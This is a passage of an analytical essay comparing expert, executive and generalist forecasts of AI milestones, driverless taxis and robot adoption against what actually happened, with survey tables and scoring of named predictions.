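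A list of scientists who were too sceptical can't show how often experts are wrong, and neither can a list of missed robot dates. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord warns against trusting eminent scientists who call a technology impossible or remote. He and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky support such warnings with cases of scientists who did so shortly before the technology arrived. The essay *Failures in technology forecasting?* accepts the warning but questions whether the cases support it so clearly, since there are only four from the whole history of technology forecasting. In one of them, the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility". When asked what he meant, he said 10%, and a single surprise doesn't discredit a forecast of 10%.

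### What researchers say when someone asks them

Surveys avoid most of this selection because they record unremarkable predictions as well as bold ones. In a survey conducted in January and February 2017, reported in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2017) asked AI researchers, roboticists and outsiders when computers might match or beat an ordinary person at most jobs. The AI researchers had published at two leading conferences, and the roboticists had published at a third or were fellows of a professional society. The outsiders were readers of the news site The Conversation who followed a link at the end of an article about an AI system that had beaten top poker players. The table gives each group's median year for three levels of probability.

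| Group | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Roboticists | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The readers expected such machines to arrive more than two decades earlier than either group of specialists did. They also judged more of the 70 listed occupations to be at risk of automation within two decades, an average of 36.5 compared with 31.1 for the AI researchers and 29.0 for the roboticists.

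Nobody knows yet who was right. If the machines arrive before 2050, the readers' median will have been closer than the AI researchers'. The survey does show that knowing a field from the inside doesn't necessarily make people expect its results sooner. It is much weaker evidence about the kind of generalists Tetlock studied, because the readers had no record as forecasters, and people who click on a story about an AI triumph may be more enthusiastic about AI than most. By contrast, LEAP's sample of the American public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%.

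Walsh's result also counts against the best objection to the seller theory, which is that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers in the first place. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this makes experts' dates for human-level AI too early by decades. If so, Walsh's specialists should have given earlier dates than outsiders, unless his readers were even more enthusiastic. The objection holds up better when comparing groups within the field. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, and those at the one devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the two mainstream ones. Walsh points to the same pattern in a survey from 2012 and 2013, where the largest group of respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence and typically gave earlier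 dates than the rest. The median date in an expert survey can therefore differ by years depending on which conferences the respondents come from.

Surveyed researchers can also make bold forecasts. In 2018, the median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five years ended in 2023, but the forecast has not been scored because no agency measures the share of paid tasks AI could do.

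A survey that Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, ran in 2016 is easier to check. She asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a school history essay. Scott Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the researchers' median date was too early for six milestones, too late for six, and exactly right for the essay. That is evidence against a general tendency to optimism. But the same researchers gave 2061 or 2138 for machines that could outdo people at all work, depending on whether the question used the word "tasks" or "occupations". A 77-year shift caused by wording suggests they had no firm view, which makes the gap between Walsh's specialists and his readers less impressive.

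Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast and none came later. But the earliest median date in the new survey was 2024, so grading it in 2023 could reveal only forecasts that were too pessimistic, just as a list of missed dates reveals only those that were too optimistic. Still, the surveyed researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If their probabilities had been sound, only about three of the 32 milestones should have come that unexpectedly early. This suggests the researchers were too pessimistic, although ChatGPT alone accounts for five of the milestones, so this is partly one surprise counted several times.

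### Right about the direction, wrong about the year

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a leading neural network researcher, said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo Clinic radiologist who still read the scans herself, using an AI tool that saved her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. Hinton has conceded that he spoke too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

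There is a serious argument for this, though it can sound like an excuse. If the use of a technology grows by a constant factor each year, a small error in timing becomes a large error in quantity. Suppose a service has 8,000 users and doubles every year. One forecaster knows it will keep doubling but expects every stage three years too soon. A more cautious forecaster sees that it gained 4,000 users last year and assumes it will gain the same number every year.

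| Years from now | Actual users | Forecast three years early | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 64,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 16,000 | 128,000 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 512,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 256,000 | 2,048,000 | 28,000 |

Today the early forecast looks absurd, at eight times the true number (2³), and the cautious one looks exactly right. Within a year the cautious forecast is too low. By the fifth year it is too low by a factor of nine, while the early forecast is still too high by a factor of eight, so someone who scored the two only today would trust the wrong forecaster about the future.

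Which forecaster has the larger error depends on the measure. The early forecaster's error is larger in every row when counted in users. The cautious forecaster's error, measured as a ratio or in years, starts at zero, keeps growing and is the larger of the two by year five. Signed error, as defined earlier, gives the right direction for both forecasters but can make the early one look far worse than a three-year mistake deserves.

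LEAP's forecasts for driverless taxis can be read as a disagreement about timing. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster 8%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the share doubles every year, it would grow from 8% to 20% in only about 16 months.

The example favours the early forecaster in two ways. It assumes that the doubling continues, which nobody in year zero can know. If growth had stopped at 16,000 users, the early forecast would have been wrong. It also fixes the error at three years, whereas the researchers' date for a typical milestone moved three years later between Grace's two surveys, which were six years apart. If a forecast date keeps moving like that, "a few years early" understates the error. And unless the forecaster names a date after which the forecast counts as wrong, no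 outcome can refute the defence that it was "wrong about the timing but not the direction".

Some decisions depend mainly on a forecast's direction rather than its timing. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls people who staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important, among them Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic. Matthews thought it a bad bet at the time and now thinks it succeeded beyond anything he had imagined. These people didn't need to know the year, because starting early does little harm over a long career if the field grows, and they could adjust as they went.

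Many other decisions depend on the date. Hinton's advice was about training radiologists, which takes years, so a country that had followed it in 2016 would have been short of them by 2021, even if the machines arrived later. A firm that builds for 64,000 customers and gets 8,000 has to pay for unused capacity for three years, and it may go bankrupt before the forecast comes true. A firm that plans for straight-line growth can be too cautious, with room for only 28,000 people in year five, when 256,000 want the service. Whether it is worse to be early or late depends on what the decision-maker stands to lose, so even a forecaster who is right about the direction should give a date and some idea of how far off it might be.

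### Three disagreements about the facts

Much of the dispute is about whether surveyed specialists were too optimistic, or only executives. If researchers with nothing to sell gave deployment dates that were about right on average, there is no general bias among specialists to explain, and the remedy is to ignore product announcements. The surveys are inconclusive. Most respondents in 1972 gave dates that were too early, the researchers surveyed in 2016 showed no clear bias in either direction, and those surveyed in 2022 gave dates that were too late for the milestones decided so far. Nearly all the survey questions were about what machines could do rather than how many people would use them.

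Specialists could be badly wrong about deployment and still be the best forecasters available, so they have to be compared with generalists on the same questions. Superforecasters tend to expect somewhat less from AI than LEAP's experts do, but not always. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Superforecasters also expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the experts expected 25%. Only outcomes can show whether these differences, in either direction, made superforecasters more accurate.

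The views also differ on whether the forecasting error changes direction between capability and deployment or along some other line. In Grace's 2016 survey, researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021 and to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. Machines still couldn't fold laundry that well in 2023, but by 2026 AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. Since the researchers were too early on one capability and too late on the other, the dividing line may be between physical and digital tasks. Angry Birds is an exception, because they expected AI to beat the video game's best players by 2020, and it still hadn't in 2023. The explanations could be tested by asking specialists to forecast when a robot will do a physical job even once and how many people will use a purely digital product. If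 they are too early only about the robot, the trouble lies with the physical world, and if they are too early only about the product, it lies with deployment.

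## Self-driving cars: what each group forecast and what happened

A driverless taxi is both a robot and a paid service, so forecasts about self-driving cars can't show whether predicted AI dates go wrong because of the difficulty of operating in the physical world or of deployment. The forecasts are unusually varied, with dates or probabilities from company heads, industry insiders, an open forecasting crowd, and a few individuals with money or a reputation at stake. But these groups rarely answered the same question, so most of the evidence compares a single group's forecasts with what happened. The only direct comparison between groups is a LEAP question about the driverless share of ride-hailing trips, which stays open until the end of 2027.

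### What had arrived by late 2026

At the end of October 2026, Waymo was operating driverless taxis in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had started the year in five. In February it reported more than 400,000 rides a week. By September it was providing about 357,000 a week in California alone, 50% more than a year earlier, according to the regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

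The number of cities Waymo serves depends on what counts as open. At the start of September, Waymo began gradually admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, after tens of thousands of people had signed up. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put the new total at 14 cities, and Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, put it at 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo did not let everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa download the app and hail a car until 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026).

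Waymo had little competition in the United States in mid-2026. According to Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Amazon's Zoox covered a much smaller part of San Francisco than Waymo and was not really available to the public, and Tesla's taxis all had a human driver on board or following in another car. When McKinsey's *Where to next?* appeared, China had more than 250,000 driverless rides a week and the United States had more than 450,000.

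None of this is profitable yet. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. In California, Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles that quarter without a passenger.

### Executives who named a date

In 2014 Daimler's chairman said fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025 (Brooks 2020). In 2019 the company announced a "reality check", saying that making the cars safe had proved harder than it had thought and that it now doubted how much they would earn (Brooks 2020). Ford thought it could bring the technology to market in 2021. But in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo, their joint venture, after spending $3.6 billion (Brooks 2023).

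Google came closer. In 2015, Chris Urmson's goal was that his son wouldn't need to take a driving test in about 2020. By the end of 2019 Google's project, now a company named Waymo, was running taxis with nobody at the wheel in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. The service had about 1,500 monthly users and wasn't open to the public. It didn't run in the rain, and a remote safety driver watched every ride. The cars could drive themselves, at least on dry suburban streets, but the service couldn't replace a driving licence.

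In 2019 Musk forecast a million self-driving Tesla taxis in 2020, but there were still none at the start of 2023. Tesla opened a service in Austin in 2025 with 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. That October Musk said the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year. By November he was promising only to double it, to 60, according to Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Musk also wanted to be in six more cities by the end of 2025, and Tesla reached none of them. These later misses are more revealing than the 2019 one, which was made when nobody knew how hard the software would be, because in October 2025 Musk knew how many cars he had and the deadline was less than three months away.

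These examples are all hand-picked. A slide that Brooks uses in his talks is better evidence because he took the predictions on it from a web page in March 2017, before anyone knew the outcomes. It lists 20 by major executives, 18 of them with dates up to 2025. On 1 January 2026, Brooks reported that none of the 18 had come true, even late. If the executives had been giving their median estimates, about nine should have come true on time.

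The slide still over-represents bold statements. Brooks also judges strictly: he doesn't count Waymo's cars as fully self-driving, and a more lenient judge might have given Daimler's chairman some credit. The 18 errors aren't independent either, because one shared misjudgement about the difficulty of driving could account for all of them. But no plausible change to the scoring would make the list look balanced.

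Waymo's recent promises have a better record. It said it would open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and did. It then announced five more US cities for 2026 and had added ten by the end of October 2026. But it looks likely to miss a larger target. When Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, it said the money would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. Eight months later it was in about nine more US cities than in February, which left roughly a dozen to open in November and December.

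Waymo, Ford and Tesla were all forecasting their own products, so planning from the inside doesn't explain this record by itself. Waymo was forecasting that it would repeat what it had already done in other cities, while the executives who missed by years had no working service to extrapolate from.

### What the industry told McKinsey

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed industry decision-makers about autonomous vehicles in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The respondents are specialists, and most have an interest in the technology succeeding, but they were answering a questionnaire rather than addressing investors.

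Their dates slipped anyway. McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, which covers the 2023 survey, reports that the expected timeline was two to three years later on average than in 2021. By 2025 it had slipped another one to two years for most uses. Respondents now expected robotaxis at large scale in 2030 rather than 2029, private cars that drive themselves in cities in 2032 rather than 2030, and fully autonomous trucks in 2032 rather than 2031. The robotaxi date may not have moved, however, since the 2023 article already gave it as 2030.

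A forecast date can slip by a year every year without any mistake in the reasoning behind it. The industry's dates slipped by at least two years between 2021 and 2023, so the expected wait got no shorter. Between 2023 and 2025, most of them slipped by less than two years, so the wait began to shrink.

None of the forecast dates in the series has arrived yet. If the robotaxi forecast shifted by the average amount between the first two surveys, the 2021 respondents expected robotaxis at large scale in about 2027 or 2028. "Large scale" also isn't defined clearly enough to judge whether a forecast came true. On accuracy, the surveys show only that respondents think their earlier answers were too optimistic, and they may be right.

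For private cars, the respondents changed their minds about how much automation to expect as well as when. At Level 2 on the scale engineers use, the driver supervises the car at all times. At Level 3 the driver can do something else while the system is in control but may have to take over, and at Level 4 the car needs no human within a set area and range of weather. In 2023, 52% of respondents expected the mass market to move to Level 3 or above. Two years later 39% did, and the largest group, 49%, expected the market in 2035 to centre on an enhanced Level 2.

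In 2023 about 60% of respondents named regulation as the biggest bottleneck. By 2025 high costs were clearly their main complaint, and regulation and liability ranked in the middle. Cost estimates had risen by 50 to 60% for autonomous trucks but had barely changed for robotaxis. McKinsey suggests this is because robotaxis are already expanding and industry leaders have a better idea of what they require. As with Waymo's city launches, the specialists' estimates became steadier once there was a product on the road.

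### A crowd of generalists, 2016 to 2018

Generalists were forecasting driverless cars over some of the same years. In *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde describe two tournaments they ran with Good Judgment on its public site. (Rahul Kapoor, of the Wharton School, is not the Sayash Kapoor who co-wrote *The missing quadrant*.) The second tournament ran from July 2017 to August 2018 and drew nearly 1,600 people, who made nearly 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions. Anyone could join and revise a forecast at any time. No panel of specialists answered the same questions, so the crowd's forecasts can be compared only with what happened.

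Eight of the questions were about autonomous vehicles.

| Question | Crowd early on | Crowd later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Uber settle or lose Waymo's trade-secrets lawsuit before July 2018? | 75% yes | Little change | Yes |
| Will the US president sign a law before 2018 allowing more autonomous cars that don't meet standard safety rules? | 30% yes | Falls to 0% | No |
| How many times will developers have copied Baidu's open driving software by 30 March 2018? | Split between three ranges, none above 3,000 | Settles on 2,001–3,000 in the last month | 2,001–3,000 |
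| Will Waymo launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018? | 75% yes | 15% yes | Yes |
| Will General Motors test an autonomous car in New York City before April 2018? | 70% yes | 35% by mid-January, then 0% | No |
| How many autonomous-car accident reports will California receive in the first half of 2018? | Up to 90% on fewer than 10 | About 60% on 20–29 near the end | 26 |
| Will Audi sell or lease a car with its Level 3 Traffic Jam Pilot before 20 July 2018? | Near 0% | Peaks at 20%, then 0% | No |
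| How many companies will hold California permits for testing without a driver on 1 July 2018? | 70% on one to three | 93% on none | None |

Rahul Kapoor and colleagues judged that the crowd started out optimistic on six of the eight questions, all but those on the law and the Audi. But only three of those six early forecasts, on General Motors, the accident reports and the testing permits, turned out too optimistic. On the other three, Uber settled, the question about Waymo's service resolved yes, and developers copied Baidu's software rather more than most of the crowd had first expected. On the five yes-or-no questions, the opening forecasts had rough signed errors of −0.25, +0.30, −0.25, +0.70 and about zero, an average of +0.10. Without the General Motors question, the average is slightly negative.

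On the Waymo question, the crowd first favored the correct answer and then moved away from it. Its probability of yes began at about 75%, fell to 25% in January, and then stayed at 15% for over a month until the question resolved yes in March. Forecasters were more deeply split than the 15% figure suggests, as nearly everyone was more than 80% sure of either yes or no. Those who said no cited legal liability and public mistrust of the technology, while those who said yes pointed out that Waymo already had a permit in Arizona.

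Which side was right depended on the question's wording. A service for members of Waymo's Early Rider programme counted as "open to the public", and a Waymo employee could be in the car as long as they weren't in the driver's seat. If the question had required a service that anyone could ride, "no" would have been correct, because the Chandler service was still not open to everyone at the end of 2019. The crowd's 15% was therefore a good forecast of what most people would take the question to mean, even though it was a bad forecast of the question as written.

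The questions on electric cars better show how the crowd treated company announcements. Tesla had said it aimed to deliver 100,000 to 200,000 of its new Model 3 cars in the second half of 2017. Asked how many it would deliver by July 2018, the crowd put nearly 90% of its probability on totals between 50,000 and 200,000. Then Tesla reported building little more than 200 in the third quarter, although Musk had predicted more than 1,600 by September. Early in 2018 the crowd put over 70% on fewer than 50,000 deliveries. The true number was about 28,400. These generalists believed Tesla at first, rather than starting with a sceptical outside view of what car companies say, and changed their minds when it missed its numbers.

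They also believed General Motors, which had announced plans to test in New York. They lowered that forecast over the winter, and cut it to almost zero after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018.

Of the 17 questions, the crowd was right from the start on five, switched to the right answer later on ten, and was still wrong at the end on two. Its other failure was a second Model 3 question, where forecasters relied on a website's estimate of how many cars Tesla had built, but the question was about how many it had delivered. Some of the correct answers were close calls. The crowd at first saw a nearly 80% chance that Tesla would announce a wholly owned factory in China by 1 July 2018, then moved to "no". That was right, but Tesla announced the factory only nine days after the deadline, on 10 July.

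Some participants were better than others. Three of the top ten in the second tournament had also been in the top ten in the first, although only 143 of the nearly 1,600 participants had taken part in both. *Peering into a crystal ball* (Kapoor and Wilde, 2023) used tournaments on the car industry from 2016 to 2019 to study what good forecasters do differently. Those who adjusted their forecasts in proportion to the news, without ignoring what they already knew, were more accurate, regardless of experience or expertise. Those who never updated or who overreacted were significantly less accurate. Careful updating helped less when uncertainty was high.

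This finding is about the habit of careful updating and doesn't compare specialists with amateurs. Updating carefully can improve both an engineer's forecasts and an amateur's, and the engineer's can still be more accurate because the engineer may start closer to the truth. The finding does suggest that a specialist who announces a date and then defends it for years misses accuracy that anyone could gain by updating. The limit at high uncertainty also matters for driverless cars, because the news about them in those years was often hard to interpret.

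### A sceptic who keeps score

Brooks, the roboticist, is a cautious expert who expects adoption to be slow. He published dated predictions on 1 January 2018. Some say that an event will happen *by* a certain year, but most say *no earlier than* a certain year. He marks the second kind accurate if the event hasn't happened before that year begins, and marks himself too pessimistic if it has.

A "no earlier than" prediction suits a cautious forecaster because it counts as accurate even if the event comes decades after the stated year. It can be wrong only by being too pessimistic. Brooks noticed this and added a colour for predictions that were technically correct but look too optimistic years later. His rules still give no signed error for an event that hasn't happened, because he never said when he expected it.

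| Prediction about driverless vehicles | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane reserved for cars in driverless mode | 2021 | Nobody has built one, and Brooks now calls the date too optimistic |
| A taxi service in a major US city with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Cruise began night-time rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Driverless parcel delivery in a small part of a major city | 2023 | Not before 2023, and Amazon had abandoned its own project |
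| A profitable garage where cars park themselves | 2023 | Not before 2023 |
| Taxi services in 10 major cities | 2025 | Waymo passed 10 in 2026 |
| Taxi services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 in October 2026 |
| A taxi in a major city that stops wherever the passenger likes, within a limited area | 2032 | Disputed |

(For the taxi with fixed stops, Brooks's 2020 table has 2022 and his later ones have 2021. By his rules he was right either way.)

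Many readers thought these dates very pessimistic in 2018. Brooks now says he was "a little too optimistic" overall, and he clearly was about reserved lanes. He also predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from part of its area between 2027 and 2031, but he says no city, except perhaps Singapore, has considered the idea. Cruise, the first company to offer a regular service in the centre of a major US city, looked like a success but was fragile. At the end of 2022 it had about 32 cars in San Francisco and was losing $5 million a day. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later.

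On his prediction for 2032, he admits that by 2024 Waymo already had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". But he doesn't count it, because remote staff help the cars and the cars stop in fewer places than human drivers would. He calls such cases "hemming and hawing", meaning that the technology seems to have arrived, but not in the form that everyone promised.

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 supports his point about the remote staff. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go, which a human driver would not need. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and the company suspended the service in the area.

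Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed remote staff stepped in every few miles. The California data show 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles, according to Hubbard. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a count of stops could leave out advice to a moving car. But if the official rate is roughly right, the cars are doing nearly all of the driving.

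In mid-2026 Brooks agreed to count services with remote operators towards his prediction about 50 cities. He said he would still be right, because Waymo would have to grow from ten cities at the end of 2026 to 50 by the end of 2027. Waymo is already in 15 cities, after tripling its number in 2026, and would have to slightly more than triple it again to reach 50. Its published list has 15 more cities, so it will probably still fall well short. Brooks's prediction therefore looks safe, though by a smaller margin than he thought.

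He discussed the looser rule only for the 50 cities. If he also applied it to the 2032 prediction, his only remaining objection would be that the cars are too selective about where they stop. Without that objection, he would have been eight years too pessimistic, a much larger error than any he admits to on driverless taxis. Whether this specialist was too optimistic or too pessimistic about them depends mostly on how he himself chose to define "driverless".

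### Bets between an outsider and the industry

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets, because nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. By his own account he had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the subject, so he was a well-informed outsider on this question.

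Christiano lost the bet, as Phoenix was the only city that clearly met the terms in July 2023. The people who had disagreed with him included academics and people in technology companies. Most thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. Looking back, Christiano said he should have given 30 to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

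Contrary to the usual story, the people building the cars were more cautious than the outsider, and they were right about the date in question. Christiano took this as evidence against the belief that the whole field had been wildly optimistic, a belief he attributed to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. The evidence is weak, since it relies on one man's memory of his conversations and covers only three insiders. But it agrees with the finding that surveyed AI researchers were more cautious than executives.

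When he lost the bets, Christiano made a new forecast. He expected it to take about two and a half years, until January 2026, for the public to be able to hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. In 2026 he reported that Waymo listed 11 cities, all among the 50 largest, though he believed a few still had waiting lists. He thought the milestone would come a little under six months later than he had forecast.

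Christiano also said that self-driving deployment had been faster than most technical people expected in 2016. That can be true even though he lost the bets, because a bet with a single deadline shows only whether the event happened by then. Someone who thought in 2016 that ten cities would take until 2035 would have won money from Christiano in 2023 and still have been nine years too pessimistic. Nobody recorded what dates his opponents had in mind, so their average error is unknown. The best published forecast for the ten-city milestone is Brooks's "no earlier than 2025". Waymo reached the milestone about a year later, although Brooks had also imagined cars that people would drive themselves at other times.

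### The share of rides, and LEAP's open question

The median LEAP expert expected vehicles at Level 4 or above to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how one superforecaster, Dan Mayland, arrived at 2.2%.

Mayland, also a co-author of the LEAP research, first checked what counts as ride-hailing, whether the definition of Level 4 was likely to change, and whether companies other than Waymo would publish enough data to settle the question. The question came with a baseline of 0.27% for the end of 2024. He concluded from Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis that the share was doubling each year, and three doublings of 0.27% give 2.2%.

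Next he imagined that his forecast had been wrong and asked why. It might be too low if regulators relaxed and Musk managed to turn existing Teslas into driverless taxis all at once. An accident could also set off a backlash and make the forecast too high, because one year without growth makes a large difference to anything that grows exponentially. He thought the experts had probably paid too little attention to factories and to the slow work of satisfying regulators city by city.

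This is an example of the outside view, and it could easily have failed with a different choice of trend. Mayland's forecasts also aren't typical of superforecasters. He was one of the optimists about 2030, when he expected continued doubling to bring the figure to 17.3%, closer to the expert median of 20% than to the superforecaster median of 8%.

Nobody publishes the current national share. The rough estimates below use figures available in 2026 and assume that Murphy and colleagues' total of 13.6 million trips a day, or about 95 million a week, hasn't changed much.

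| Basis | Driverless rides a week | Share of US ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's figure in February 2026 | 400,000 | 0.4% |
| National estimate from California's rides in September 2026 | 500,000 | 0.5% |
| Herger's headline figure in September 2026 | 930,000 | 1.0% |
| Needed on average through 2027 for Mayland's forecast | 2.1 million | 2.2% |
| Needed on average through 2027 for the expert median | 7 million | 7.3% |

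The California row assumes that the state's share of Waymo's business is the same as its share of the fleet in August 2025, when it had about 1,300 of some 1,840 cars. Waymo has since opened in many cities elsewhere, so the national figure is probably higher than this row implies. Herger's figure of four million trips a month comes from a headline with a question mark and is best treated as an upper limit. The true share in the autumn of 2026 was therefore probably between 0.5% and 1%.

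A full year of data gives a more reliable baseline. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, about 0.3% of the estimated national total. To reach Mayland's 2.2% in 2027, driverless rides would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 in each of the two years. To reach the expert median, they would have to grow by a factor of nearly five each year. Waymo more than tripled its rides in 2025, so Mayland's pace is possible. But its growth in California has since slowed to 50% a year, and rides there fell in the summer of 2026, after it took its cars off the freeways for more than two months because of safety incidents. If driverless rides doubled each year from the 2025 total, they would reach only 1.2% in 2027.

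The question is still open, and new cities or a real Tesla service could change the result. For now, the experts' median of 7.3% looks much too high and Mayland's forecast of 2.2% looks somewhat high. If the answer turned out to be 1.5%, the experts' median would be 5.8 percentage points too high and Mayland's forecast 0.7 points too high.

### Better foresight or faster correction

The generalists' record on cars is stronger evidence of faster correction than of better foresight. The Good Judgment crowd lost confidence in General Motors and in Tesla's delivery targets within a few months. Daimler took five years to back away from its chairman's date, and Ford was still funding Argo after its own target year had passed. In 2025, industry respondents to McKinsey's survey were still pushing their forecasts to later dates.

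Some of this difference comes from the format. The crowd's questions ran for between two months and a year, and a forecast of "yes" ought to fall as a deadline approaches and nothing happens. The General Motors question was open for 135 days. If the crowd's 70% had meant the same small chance of a test starting each day, it should have dropped to 49% by mid-January. The crowd was then at 35%, so the passage of time explains more than half of the fall. A survey held every two years can't record changes of mind in between. Specialists might well have corrected just as quickly if they could have revised their forecasts every day and been scored on them.

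The forecasters also had different incentives. Members of the crowd improved their scores by abandoning a bad forecast, while a chief executive who did the same would have had to explain it to shareholders. The insiders who talked privately to Christiano did not have to do that, and their scepticism about 2023 was justified. The record on cars therefore gives good reason to discount company announcements, but much less reason to think that an engineer's private estimate is worse than an amateur's.

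LEAP will provide the first proper comparison when 2027 is over, but the organisers didn't choose the panel's experts for their knowledge of vehicles. If the superforecasters prove more accurate than these AI experts, it will still be unclear whether they could forecast better than the people who run driverless taxis.

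## Robots in homes, warehouses and factories

Driverless taxis face two difficulties, operating in the physical world and getting people to adopt them. These are easier to separate in forecasts about robots. Factories have used robot arms for about sixty years and households have bought robot vacuum cleaners for more than twenty, so forecasts about those machines are mostly about sales. Nobody has yet built a robot that can do housework in general, so a forecast about one is also about whether it can be built. Forecasters often expected too few factory arms, and their worst forecasts are about machines that still can't do the job. This suggests that slow adoption isn't the main reason for missed dates, because it should have made forecasts too optimistic for both kinds of machine.

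Nearly all the forecasts with dates come from specialists, such as robot makers, their trade association and working roboticists. No generalists answered the same questions, so the specialists' forecasts can only be compared with what happened.

### Vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers

In 2004 the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, estimated that about 610,000 robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers were in use. They expected buyers to add more than 4 million between 2004 and 2007, according to UN News' *Robots are taking an increasing number of jobs, new UN report says* (2004). The total would have to grow by about 66% a year. It grew at almost exactly that rate in the first year, to over a million, according to UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005). But in 2007 the IFR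 projected sales of only about 1.34 million domestic robots for 2007 to 2010, a third of what it had expected for 2004 to 2007, so sales had probably fallen well behind the forecast by then.

The forecasters also misjudged which household robot would become most common. Lawnmowers made up 570,000 of the robots in use in 2004, and the forecasters expected them still to be the majority in 2007, with use of window-washing and pool-cleaning robots soon growing quickly, according to a CBS News report on the survey at the time. The vacuum cleaner became the standard household robot instead. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers built 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners.

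A later forecast did better. IFR's *31 million robots helping in households worldwide by 2019* (2016) predicted 31 million household robots between 2016 and 2019. According to Denain and Rivière, output of wheeled robots has recently doubled every three and a half years. Extending that trend back from 2025 gives about 31 million for the same four years. The close match is partly luck, because the trend is based on 2022 to 2025 and includes some robots that don't work in homes, but the forecast was probably about the right size.

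These forecasts concerned simple machines already on sale. The *IFR/UNECE 2004 World Robotics survey* (2005) also predicted that service robots would help old and disabled people and guard homes, but only "in the long run". This part of the forecast has made the least progress, but nobody can count it as a miss because it had no date.

### Factory arms

The Federation bases its forecasts for industrial robots on an analysis of technical and economic conditions and on the judgement of leading robot makers, robot users and national robot associations (IFR, 2017). Most of these people would benefit from a growing market, so if sellers exaggerate, the forecasts should be too high.

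In the early 2000s, the forecasts were too low. The table compares three successive forecasts with what happened. The first comes from *UN Report Predicts Robot Sales Recovery* (2003), and the other two come from the 2004 and 2005 surveys.

| Survey | Forecast for world sales | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 7.4% growth a year for three years | 19% growth in 2003 and 17% in 2004 |
| 2004 | About 7% a year, from 81,800 robots in 2003 to 106,000 in 2007 | 17% growth in 2004, then 13% more orders in the first half of 2005 |
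| 2005 | About 6% a year from 2005 to 2008 | A strong start, but growth below 4% in 2008 |

The forecasts for 2004 were about 10 percentage points too low. If sales in all of 2005 grew as fast as orders did in the first half, they reached about 108,000 robots, more than the forecast for 2007. The forecasters slightly cut the growth rate they predicted each year even though the market was growing more than twice as fast, perhaps because they expected it to return to a normal pace.

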